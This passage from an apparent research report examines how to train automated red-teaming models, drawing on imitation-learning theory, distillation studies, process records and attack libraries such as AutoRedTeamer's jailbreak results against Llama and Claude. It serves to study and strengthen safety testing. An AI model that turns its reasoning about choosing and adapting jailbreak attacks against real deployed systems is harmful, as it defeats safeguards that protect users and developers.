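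## Learning from finished outputs alone

The simplest way to train an automated red-teamer is to collect prompts that worked and fine-tune a model on them. Developers tried something similar with chatbots in early 2023. ChatGPT was well ahead of any model they could download, so they fine-tuned smaller models on the many ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. Some believed they had nearly caught up, and the developers of one such model, Vicuna, estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

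In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own copies and tested them more thoroughly. They collected about 50,000 conversations shared by users, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research data set and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as at least as good.

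### Copies that sounded like ChatGPT

On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, however, where answers are right or wrong, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. One copy explained a machine-learning algorithm in a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or plenty of time could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

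A developer who judged a red-teaming model trained by imitation only by reading its prompts could make the same mistake. The prompts might have the right length, vocabulary and structure and still fail, so the obvious safeguard is to run them against a target.

Gudibande and colleagues had more success when they imitated ChatGPT on one narrow task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fine-tuned on those alone. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test, and the other models scored as follows:

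| Starting model | Before imitation | After imitating shared conversations | After imitating the narrow set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The larger model closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Some of these changes may be due to answer format, because the test counted only exact matches, which favours a model that has learned to answer in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge.

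This is fairly encouraging for red-teaming, which is a narrow task and already well covered in modern models' training data. But the right attack depends on the target, unlike the answer to a factual question, which is the same whoever asks.

### What passes from one model to another

Newer studies suggest that very small models still learn form more easily than ability. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, tried to teach a model with 0.6 billion parameters to check its own work, using 1,085 examples written by larger models. On a coding test that allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens (fragments of words), the original model solved 36% of the problems and the trained one 28%. The trained model's score had seemed to double in an earlier run, in which the test software cut answers off after 512 tokens. The model did learn to write phrases like "let me reconsider",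 but after a scripted correction it fixed its answer 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training.

Three points is a small difference, and these models are tiny, but another of Sadasivan's experiments gives stronger evidence. After training on examples containing correct answers about French cooking, a larger model covered fewer of the essential facts in its own answers. The examples all had the same tone and structure but different content, and Sadasivan thinks the training favoured what they had in common. A file of jailbreaks by a few red-teamers might have the same problem.

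Other results show that finished outputs can pass on more than phrasing. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports on models with under a billion parameters trained on outputs from two larger ones, only one of which reasoned before answering. The two teachers were equally good at sorting articles into categories, and their students were about equal too. But the reasoning teacher wrote better summaries, and its student scored 76.2 on checks of accuracy and substance, against 57.0 for the other student. Most of the difference came from how specific the summaries' takeaways were. Both students had the articles to work from, so the higher-scoring one had probably learned to look for concrete details, a habit visible in its teacher's finished summaries.

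Training on outputs may also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. *Imprinting* (2026) compared a teacher model that accepted harmful requests, one that avoided them, and an ordinary version. The study kept only their correct answers to the same science questions, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. It concluded that training on such answers can still shift a student model's behaviour. A model trained only on successful prompts may therefore still pick up other habits of the red-teamers who wrote them.

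The strongest performer isn't always the best teacher, either. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from Mistral, reports that a model learned more from a modest teacher than from a much stronger one during its initial training, but that the stronger teacher was better in later training. If the same is true of people, the winner of a red-teaming contest may not be the best person to imitate.

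### Why companies collect each other's outputs

AI companies treat outputs as valuable. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. "Distillation" here means training one model on another's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that developers were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

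People disagree about how much the developers gain from distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think it plausible that distillation contributes significantly to Chinese models' abilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It argues that distillation can bring large gains in areas where a developer has little training of its own, but that some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse.

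In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert argues that distillation helps most when a model is moving into a new field. Lambert says its contribution to the finished model is shrinking because developers now do much more reinforcement learning. Lambert also thinks a teacher model's answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them.

We can learn little from this commercial evidence about learning from finished outputs alone. Much of what the three developers collected showed Claude writing code and using tools over many steps, which is closer to a process record than to a file of final answers. A developer can also target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. Someone with a file of old jailbreaks can't ask the red-teamers what they would have done against a different target.

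### What the missing information is worth

Even a file of prompts from the best red-teamers lacks the target's replies, the options the red-teamers rejected and their decisions to switch approach or stop. It also lacks their failed attempts, which can show a model what to avoid. Without those attempts, a developer who sees 50 prompts using one approach and five using another can't tell whether the first is more effective or people just tried it ten times as often.

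An invented example illustrates how much an imitator loses without the replies. A target has either weakness A or weakness B, with equal probability. An expert first sends a probe, a harmless message whose reply points to the right weakness 90% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. The attack that matches the weakness works 80% of the time, and the other works 10% of the time.

The expert probes, then chooses an attack based on the reply. The first attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%.

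Now a developer fine-tunes a model on the expert's finished prompts. Half of them are A attacks and half are B attacks, so a perfect imitator produces the same mix. But the training data contains no probes or replies, so the model's choice of attack doesn't depend on the target. It succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 of the time, or 45%.

Nobody could find this problem by reading the prompts, because the imitator writes the same attacks as the expert, in the same proportions and just as well. A million more examples would leave the imitator at 45%. Keeping only the prompts that worked would also leave it there, because half of those are A attacks too.

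The difference disappears if each attacker can try both attacks. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 82%, for both the expert and the imitator. With two messages each, the expert's probe and single attack succeed 73% of the time, while the imitator's two attacks succeed 82% of the time, so when there are only two attacks to try, a second attack is more useful than a diagnostic probe.

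Diagnosis helps a great deal when there are 100 equally likely weaknesses, each with its own attack. If the probe still identifies the right weakness 90% of the time, the expert succeeds 73% of the time. The imitator's chance on one try is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.7%, nearly all of which comes from attacks that happen to work on a weakness they weren't designed for. Inie and colleagues counted 35 techniques in their interviews, and with 35 weaknesses the imitator's chance would be 12%.

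A model trained on full transcripts does much better, because the transcripts include the probe, the reply and the attack that followed. The model can learn to send the probe and act on the reply, so it matches the expert's 73%.

That lasts until a new weakness appears. The reply to the probe is then unfamiliar, and the transcripts contain no attack that fits. If the model falls back on an attack it knows, it succeeds 10% of the time. The expert may do no better at first, but they worked out what the replies for the old weaknesses meant and may be able to do the same for the new one. A developer who wants a model to learn that skill needs records from when the expert was still confused, as well as from after they mastered the target.

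### Small errors in long conversations

The expert in this example makes one choice, but a real conversation can involve dozens, and an imitator can get any of them wrong. Theorists of imitation learning describe these choices in terms of situations and actions. In a red-teaming conversation, the situation s is everything either side has written so far, and the action is the next message. The model's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

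Ordinary imitation looks for the policy that minimises

E[ℓ(s, π)], averaged over the situations that the *expert* gets into.

Here ℓ is a penalty for differing from the expert. For language models it is usually the log loss, −log π(a | s), which is large when the model gave a low probability to the action a that the expert took. The developer wants a low average penalty over the situations that the *model* gets into. This can differ a lot from the average over the expert's situations, because one odd message from the model can take the conversation somewhere the expert never went. With finished prompts, the situation s contains little beyond the goal, and none of the target's replies.

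Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly this can turn out. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model differs from the expert with probability ε in the expert's situations. If J is the total expected cost, then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The expected damage can grow with the square of the task's length because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. In a 20-step task with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, a mistake at the first step can spoil 20 steps, one at the second can spoil 19, and so on. The expected damage is at most 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1), or 2.1 steps. For a 40-step task the maximum is 8.2 steps, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

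Mistakes may do less damage in red-teaming than in this worst case. An attacker can often abandon a spoiled conversation and start a new one. And if all that matters is whether the attack eventually succeeds, the imitator's success rate falls below the expert's by at most the probability that the imitator makes any mistake. That probability is at most 20% over 20 steps, and this bound grows with T rather than T².

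### Asking the expert what to do next

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell demonstrated the problem with a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A program that learned to steer by imitating a person didn't improve as it received more laps to learn from. The person's laps were much alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the imitator never learned what to do when standing right against one and often got stuck there.

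A model trained only on smooth, successful attacks could fail to learn what to do when it is stuck. Adding more examples from experts who rarely get stuck won't fix this.

Their remedy was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which works as follows:

1. Train a model on the expert's recorded behaviour.
2. Let the model attempt the task.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each situation the model reached.
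4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat from step 2.

With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The theoretical bound also improves, to roughly J(expert) + uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to J if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task, T. If one mistake ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

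For red-teaming, this would mean letting the model attack a target and having an expert write the message they would have sent at each point. This suits tacit knowledge well because the expert can act without having to explain. But at one minute per message, 1,000 conversations with 20 messages each would take the expert about 333 hours.

A stronger model can stand in for the human expert. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model could consult an adviser during training but had to work alone in the final tests. The full method, which used the adviser's help to score the student's own attempts, reached an average success score of 59.8 across five kinds of task. When the student imitated the adviser's responses instead, it scored 55.4. With the adviser available but neither kind of update, it scored 47.5. Plain imitation therefore gave nearly two-thirds of the benefit,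 which is a good result. However, the responses answered the student's own requests for help, so they probably suited its difficulties better than a stranger's finished work would.

### Long tasks may not be the main problem

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that theorists had been too pessimistic about ordinary imitation. They studied models trained with the log loss, which is the standard way to train language models. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

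J(expert) − J(model) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J here stands for total reward instead of cost. R is the largest total reward possible, n is the number of recorded runs, and |Π| is the number of policies training could choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. If the reward is 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, R is 1 however long the conversation lasts.

This is consistent with the earlier bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues showed that the chance of departing from the expert *anywhere* in a run shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows, regardless of their length. Longer runs give an imitator more chances to go wrong but also more decisions to learn from. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Results for language generation were mostly similar, though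 less clear.

The result assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, |Π| grows with the length of the task. The result also assumes that the expert is reasonably consistent. When experts act partly at random, as red-teamers surely do, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many.

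In red-teaming, the condition most likely to fail is that some policy available to the model reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert's choices depend on something the model never sees, no amount of training can make the model reproduce them exactly.

### Experts who know more than the learner

Red-teamers often bring outside information to a conversation that even a complete transcript doesn't include. For example, a friend may have told them that a technique has started working again, or they may remember how last month's version of the target behaved.

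Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the danger with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, and in those records the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. It treats its own guess as if a knowledgeable expert had made it, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

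A longer version of the experiment used five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time. Over 20 rounds, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence settled on a bad machine in two of three runs. A model that learned only from the results of its choices found the best machine in all three. Three runs are too few to establish how often this happens, but they illustrate the mechanism.

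Something similar could happen in the example with two weaknesses. Suppose the expert already knows the weakness, so never needs to probe, and repeats the matching attack if it fails. In the transcripts, a failed A attack is always followed by another A attack. An imitator that doesn't know the weakness might pick A at random, fail, and try A again. But after one failure, the probability that the weakness is B is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, so the imitator should switch. Repeating the same attack succeeds within two attempts 57.5% of the time, while trying each attack once would succeed 82% of the time.

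This would look like the "rabbit holes" that weak players fell into at the university hacking contest. The expert's persistence was sensible because the expert knew the attack was right, but the model has copied the persistence without that knowledge.

Collecting more transcripts doesn't solve this problem, as Ortega and colleagues stress, but a method like DAgger, which consults the expert during training, can. If the expert knows that the weakness is B and sees the model fail with A, the expert will tell it to try B, and the model can learn to switch. Foster and colleagues proved that consulting the expert during training brings no general advantage when the model can represent the expert's policy. Hidden information violates that assumption, so it is a better reason to consult the expert than the length of the conversation.

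How much this matters depends on the target's replies. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when what the model observes reveals most of what the expert knew. A target that explains its refusals in detail might reveal enough, but if it answers every bad request with the same sentence, the imitator has very little evidence for correcting its guess. Developers could reduce the problem by asking red-teamers to write down, before each session, what they have heard about the target and what they expect to work.

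### When a copy beats the people it copied

A model can outperform everyone it imitates, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians whose judgments they modeled, although the discussion so far has treated the expert as the upper limit.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in chess games from an online site. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. Both played at a rating of around 1,500. They learned only from the moves and results, without ratings or rewards.

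The improvement depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the people in its data would, blunders included. Close to 0, it nearly always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's choice. A low temperature in effect takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helped a great deal in a few positions and only slightly in most.

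Voting only works if people make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass them. Its data contained less variety, and the researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. They also say their results aren't evidence that such a model can find solutions that a human expert can't.

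They proved that the same method can combine specialists' skills. If two experts are good in different situations and act randomly elsewhere, a model that imitates both can outperform either. A developer might hope for the same result from training a model on the successful prompts in Nasr and colleagues' contest, which came from many people.

However, the chess model is always given the position, whereas a file of finished prompts doesn't include the situation each red-teamer faced. Without that information, a majority vote can only find the most popular attack. In the example with two weaknesses, a model that always sent A would still succeed 45% of the time on its first try. But with two tries, it would send A twice and succeed 57.5% of the time instead of 82%. A low temperature removes blunders, but it also removes variety, which is the main strength of an attacker that can't diagnose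 its target.

### When finished prompts are enough

The best argument for training on finished prompts is that they are cheap and a developer testing its own model can usually make many attempts. With 100 weaknesses, an imitator that sends 12 different attacks succeeds about 74% of the time, slightly more often than the expert who sends one, and with 30 attacks it succeeds 97% of the time. Paying an expert to diagnose the target would make little sense if queries cost almost nothing.

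These figures depend heavily on assuming that the wrong attack still works 10% of the time. If it never works, trying 12 different attacks succeeds only 9.6% of the time and trying 30 succeeds 24%, while the expert's single attack still succeeds 72% of the time. Finished prompts should therefore be most useful against weak targets, where many attacks have some chance. The fake news task in Yu and colleagues' study was probably like this, whereas far fewer attacks had a chance on Crucible's hardest challenges.

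Training on finished prompts can also prepare a model to learn by trial and error. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from in that kind of training, so even a 10% success rate is valuable at the beginning. Lambert describes a similar role for distillation in a new field.

A developer could test how much an imitator has learned by running it against targets released after its training prompts were written, and reporting its success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. An imitator that has only learned a good mix of attacks should start far behind the expert and catch up with more attempts. If it matches the expert on the first attempt against an unfamiliar target, it has probably learned something about choosing attacks.

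## Learning from recorded reasoning and search

A model can't learn to diagnose a target from a file of finished prompts, because the file doesn't include the diagnosis. Researchers have tested whether also recording the process helps, mostly on puzzles and in simulated worlds, where a program can produce as many records as they want.

### Searches that include the mistakes

In the game Countdown, the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, for example making 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. Most combinations don't reach the target, so the player has to try a step and go back if it looks hopeless.

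In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 12 simple search strategies to generate 500,000 searches on four-number puzzles. They wrote out each search as text, including every step the program tried and every return to an earlier position. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target.

They then trained two language models from scratch, each with 250 million parameters. One learned from the searches, including dead ends, and the other only from correct solutions. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions, although its training data contained only about 285,000 correct answers and the other model's contained 500,000.

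Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out of the search text the rules of thumb that the programs used to decide what to try next. The model still came close to the programs' average accuracy, and its searches looked more like those based on one of the two rules than the other. It had apparently learned part of an unstated rule from the choices the rule produced. This is a small, artificial example of learning tacit knowledge from recorded behaviour, and the rule was much simpler than anything a red-teamer is likely to use.

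The comparison favoured the search model, which could explore many paths on each puzzle while the solution model wrote only one solution. If the solution model had three independent tries at each puzzle, and all puzzles were equally hard for it, it would solve 1 − 0.7427³, or 59%, of them. Some puzzles are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower, but extra tries could account for much of the gap.

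*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes a fairer test. One model learned from traces of depth-first search, which follows one line as far as it goes before turning back. The other learned from correct solutions and made many separate attempts. According to the Kempner Institute's shorter account of the study, which has the same title, both models had equal computing resources at test time and worked on 200 unseen Countdown puzzles. The model trained on solutions did better, solving most of the puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. The search model made far more mistakes because it closely copied the search program's route, including its pointless detours.

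A model trained on a process record therefore learns whatever search the record contains, good or bad. If the logs show people spending too long on unproductive leads, the model would learn to do the same. Gandhi and colleagues may have partly avoided this problem by mixing 12 strategies, since their model didn't settle on any one of them.

However, the process is less valuable in Countdown than in red-teaming, because the whole puzzle is visible from the start and a failed path reveals nothing the player couldn't have calculated. In red-teaming, the target's weaknesses are hidden, so its reply to a failed attack may contain information the attacker couldn't have got any other way.

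Later methods edit the record instead of copying it whole. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) finds where a failed search went wrong and adds the next correct step there. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) adds a wrong step to a partial solution, followed by a marker for going back. The paper reports accuracy more than 40% higher than from training on the best solutions alone.

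Expert red-teamers could produce something similar from old logs by reading a failed conversation, finding the message where it went wrong, and writing what they would have sent instead. This resembles DAgger, except that the failures are already in the logs. Crucible's logs alone contain about 210,000 failed queries.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether their model could go beyond the search strategies it had learned from. They had it attempt puzzles and trained it on its own successful searches. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A different form of reinforcement learning added about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 puzzles on which the original searches had failed, but another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of those. They also solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 could solve, which is the better measure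 of new ability.

### Adding a thought to every action

A log of moves doesn't include reasons. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tested whether adding them helps an imitator. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms in which an agent follows instructions such as "put a key next to the blue ball" while seeing only a small area in front of it. BabyAI comes with a program that can solve every task. For each step in a million episodes, they translated the program's plan into a short sentence, such as "open red door to explore", and paired it with the program's action.

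Their model has two parts. One writes a thought, and the other reads the thought and chooses an action. Training minimises the following sum over all the steps t of an episode:

−α log π(thought at t | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log π(action at t | mission, observations, thought at t).

The first term penalises the model when its thoughts differ from the solver's, and is weighted by α, which Hu and Clune set to 2. The second term is ordinary imitation, except that the model also receives the thought as input.

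| Training data | Parameters | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 20.6 million | 91.2% |
| Actions, larger model | 83.9 million | 91.9% |
| Actions, larger model, twice as many episodes | 83.9 million | 92.7% |
| Actions and thoughts | 82.5 million | 96.2% |

Training on thoughts as well as actions roughly halved the failure rate, from 7.3% for the best model trained on actions alone to 3.8%. Hu and Clune also tested a model that had nearly the same design as theirs but wasn't trained on thoughts, and its success rate was only 65.5%. Its results varied widely between runs and were far worse than those of the simplest imitator, so it probably just trained badly, and the 31-point gap is weak evidence for the value of thoughts.

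The advantage grew as tasks became less like those in training. When Hu and Clune gave the model the solver's own thoughts during the test, it was nearly perfect even on very hard tasks. Most of its failures without those thoughts therefore came from bad plans rather than poor execution.

Like the kart that couldn't recover from mistakes, an early version had no practice at recovering, because it had trained only with the solver's correct thoughts. In one test it set out to pick up a blue box at step 53 and was still trying when the episode ended at step 2,880. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the model's own during training.

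Asking attacker models to reason before each attack did not improve their results, but including reasoning in the examples they imitated did. Where developers compared an attacker trained only by imitation with the same attacker after further practice, the practice roughly doubled its average success rate.

### Attack libraries

Developers can also write expertise down and let a model look it up. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a library of attack methods and a separate memory of which methods had worked, alone and in combination. One part reads recent research and adds methods to the library, and another chooses among them.

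The paper tests three versions of the library against Llama-3.1-70B, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The success rate per request was 75% with only the human-developed attacks, 78% with only the attacks the system had proposed, and 82% with both. One passage gives 86% for the combined library, but both results tables and another passage give 82%, so 86% is almost certainly an error.

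If this test used the same 240 requests as the main one, the human and machine libraries differed by about seven requests, which could easily be chance. The machine library was also larger, since the system added eight attacks to the original four. The labels are misleading too, because one of the four "human" attacks uses a language model to refine prompts, and the system took its ideas from research papers by people. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that machines invent better attacks than people, but it suggests that a program can turn published methods into working attacks.

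Zhou and colleagues also tested a single prompt written by a well-known jailbreaker, without adapting it to the target. It succeeded on 63% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B but only 14% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The full system, which averaged 12 to 14 model calls per request, reached 82% and 28% respectively. Some of that advantage comes from making more attempts and some from choosing them well, but how much each contributes can't be determined from these figures.

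A library resembles Ryle's chess maxims, and the memory supplies some of the missing knowledge of when to use each entry. That knowledge comes from the system's own results, so no expert has to explain it.

### Does expert guidance help AI agents?

Many developers now give agents "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent can read as it works. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 tasks. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%.

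These gains probably overstate the benefit on an ordinary task, because the reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Some of the gain may also come from the scripts, which an agent can run without learning anything from an expert's advice.

Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write their own skills before starting. The agents then scored 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills, while curated skills raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes an agent failed to find what it had written, diverted effort from the task to writing, or wrote advice that was wrong but stated confidently. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), self-written skills beat having none but fell short of human-written ones.

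People evidently contributed something that the agents couldn't easily write for themselves, but it wasn't tacit, because someone had written it down. Skills can show how much explicit expertise helps an agent, but a developer would still need another way to capture tacit expertise.

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), skills helped agents less when they had to find the right one in a large collection than when they received it directly. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) describes human-written skills that covered what agents could already do but missed the step where the agents got stuck. This isn't surprising, given that the surgeons discussed earlier left out most of their decisions.

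### Guidance that experts didn't write

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way round the problem. The study used 700 conversations between maths tutors and young children. Each conversation ends with a child's mistake and is paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. GPT-4o read examples and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared this guidance with a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

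The guidance inferred from the experts' replies worked better than the guidance from interviews, both when GPT-4o used it to respond to new mistakes and when people with no experience of maths tutoring used it (85 to 99 people per group).

GPT-4o also scored the replies, so it may have favoured those that followed its own advice, although Cho and colleagues compared its ratings with those of experienced tutors. They also list a flexible format as a condition for success, which suggests that the three-step limit held the interview method back. The guidance captured how experts communicate, which is a large part of tutoring but in red-teaming may be closer to style than to the skill of choosing an attack.

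Still, this is evidence from real experts, and the design would suit red-teaming. Researchers could show experts and beginners the same unfinished conversations and record what each person would send next, without asking anyone to explain their choices. They could then use a model to look for what distinguishes the experts' messages from the beginners'.

### Did the stated reason cause the action?

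In BabyAI, the recorded thought always matches the reason for the solver's action, because it is translated from the plan that produced the action. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own actions.

An expert's mistaken explanation of their own choices may do no harm in training but can mislead a model later. Suppose a red-teamer drops an approach whenever the target's refusals get shorter, but believes they are reacting to a firmer tone. If refusals in the training data get firmer as they get shorter, a model that learns the stated reason will still make the right choices. Against a new target whose refusals get firmer without getting shorter, it will give up when the expert would have continued.

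Hu and Clune added some noise to their data, with a 1% chance at each step of a random thought and a few random actions, and the method still worked well. But random errors tend to cancel out over a million episodes, while a mistaken belief biases the model in the same direction every time.

Some reasoning may also leave no words to record. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason internally without writing text. On 32% of questions, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. A transcript of the final answers would not show the dropped answers or the switches. Similarly, an expert may consider an attack and reject it in half a second without leaving any record.

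Evidence also suggests that spoken thoughts contain information about decisions. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used records of 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, with or without access to what the person had said. On ten choices that the language model hadn't seen, the programs based on speech as well as behaviour fitted better for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was statistically significant.

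For 50 of the 72, adding speech also led to a different type of program, such as one that weighed each gamble as a whole before comparing the two. The paper doesn't report how often two runs on behaviour alone would disagree, so it's unclear how much of this difference came from the speech. The programs also had only nine choices to learn from, so almost any extra information might have helped. A red-teamer's log can contain hundreds of decisions, so speech may add less to it.

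Better prediction doesn't prove that a particular reason is true, but researchers could test some reasons by experiment. If a red-teamer says that a phrase in a refusal made them change approach, researchers could show other experts the same conversation with only that phrase removed. If those experts change approach just as often as experts who see the original, the phrase probably wasn't the cause.

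### Who acted, and who wrote the reasons

Most of the evidence that process data helps comes from records that machines wrote, at least in part. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), for example, researchers recorded people using computers, then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet each action with the screenshot and earlier steps, and had it write the thought behind the action. Because Claude was given the action, it could always produce a sensible reason for it. Such reasons may well help a model learn, but they can't include anything Claude couldn't infer from the record.

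In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers to make 24, and used software to transcribe and annotate the speech. This is the largest human record of this kind found for this report.

| Record | Who acted | Where the reasons came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Search programs | No reasons recorded |
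| Hu and Clune | A solver program | The solver's plan, translated |
| *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, afterwards |
| Cho and colleagues | Human tutors | GPT-4o, from the tutors' replies |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | People | Their own speech |

Countdown is a generalised version of the Game of 24, so researchers could repeat the Countdown experiment with human searches and see whether people's dead ends are as useful as a program's. Human speech is less complete than a program's log, but people may search more cleverly.

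For attackers, SRI's recordings of five hackers come closest in form, since they combine detailed logs with the hackers' thinking aloud. But the sessions were short, and the targets were ordinary computer systems. Crucible has far more attempts, on the right kind of target, but doesn't include the attackers' reasons for what they tried.

To test whether red-teamers' stated reasons add anything, a developer could train four models on the same red-teaming sessions: one on the finished prompts, one on full transcripts, one on transcripts with the red-teamers' spoken thoughts, and one on transcripts with thoughts a machine wrote afterwards. All four would then attack new targets under the same query limit. If the model trained on human thoughts did better than the one trained on machine-written thoughts, the red-teamers had said something a machine couldn't infer from their behaviour. If the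 model trained on plain transcripts did just as well, developers could stop asking red-teamers to explain their thinking.

### What to record

A useful process record of a human red-teamer would include:

- the goal, the rule for judging success, and the exact version and settings of the target;
- what the red-teamer had heard about the target beforehand, and the source of any borrowed prompts;
- every message and reply in order, with times, including edits, abandoned branches and fresh conversations;
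- any programs or AI assistants the red-teamer used, and what these produced;
- a prediction of the target's reply before at least some messages;
- what the red-teamer said while working, kept apart from any explanation they gave later;
- a judge's verdict on each reply, next to the red-teamer's own;
- complete failures, and beginners' sessions on the same targets.

Software can capture the messages, times and settings automatically. Recording the red-teamer's predictions takes more effort, but it would test their sense that a target is about to give way. Keeping live speech separate from later explanations lets a developer leave out whichever is less reliable. Abandoned branches matter because a transcript without them would suggest that the red-teamer never went wrong.

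Getting people to keep talking may be the hardest part of recording their reasoning. *PointAloud* (2026), which is about recording people's spoken thoughts as they use software, lists several obstacles: people often don't know what the system is capturing, they may not feel encouraged to speak, and the system's responses can distract them. They also need to benefit from the effort, and a tool that turned a red-teamer's remarks into searchable notes might provide that benefit.

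## A red-teamer trained by practice: GPT-Red

Recording experts at work is slow, and even a very good record may leave out what guided them. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning needs no expert to copy, because it learns from its own successes and failures. Automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that didn't work, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* presented an early attacker of this kind intended to fix that. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a later one that looked for prompt injections against the company's browser agent.

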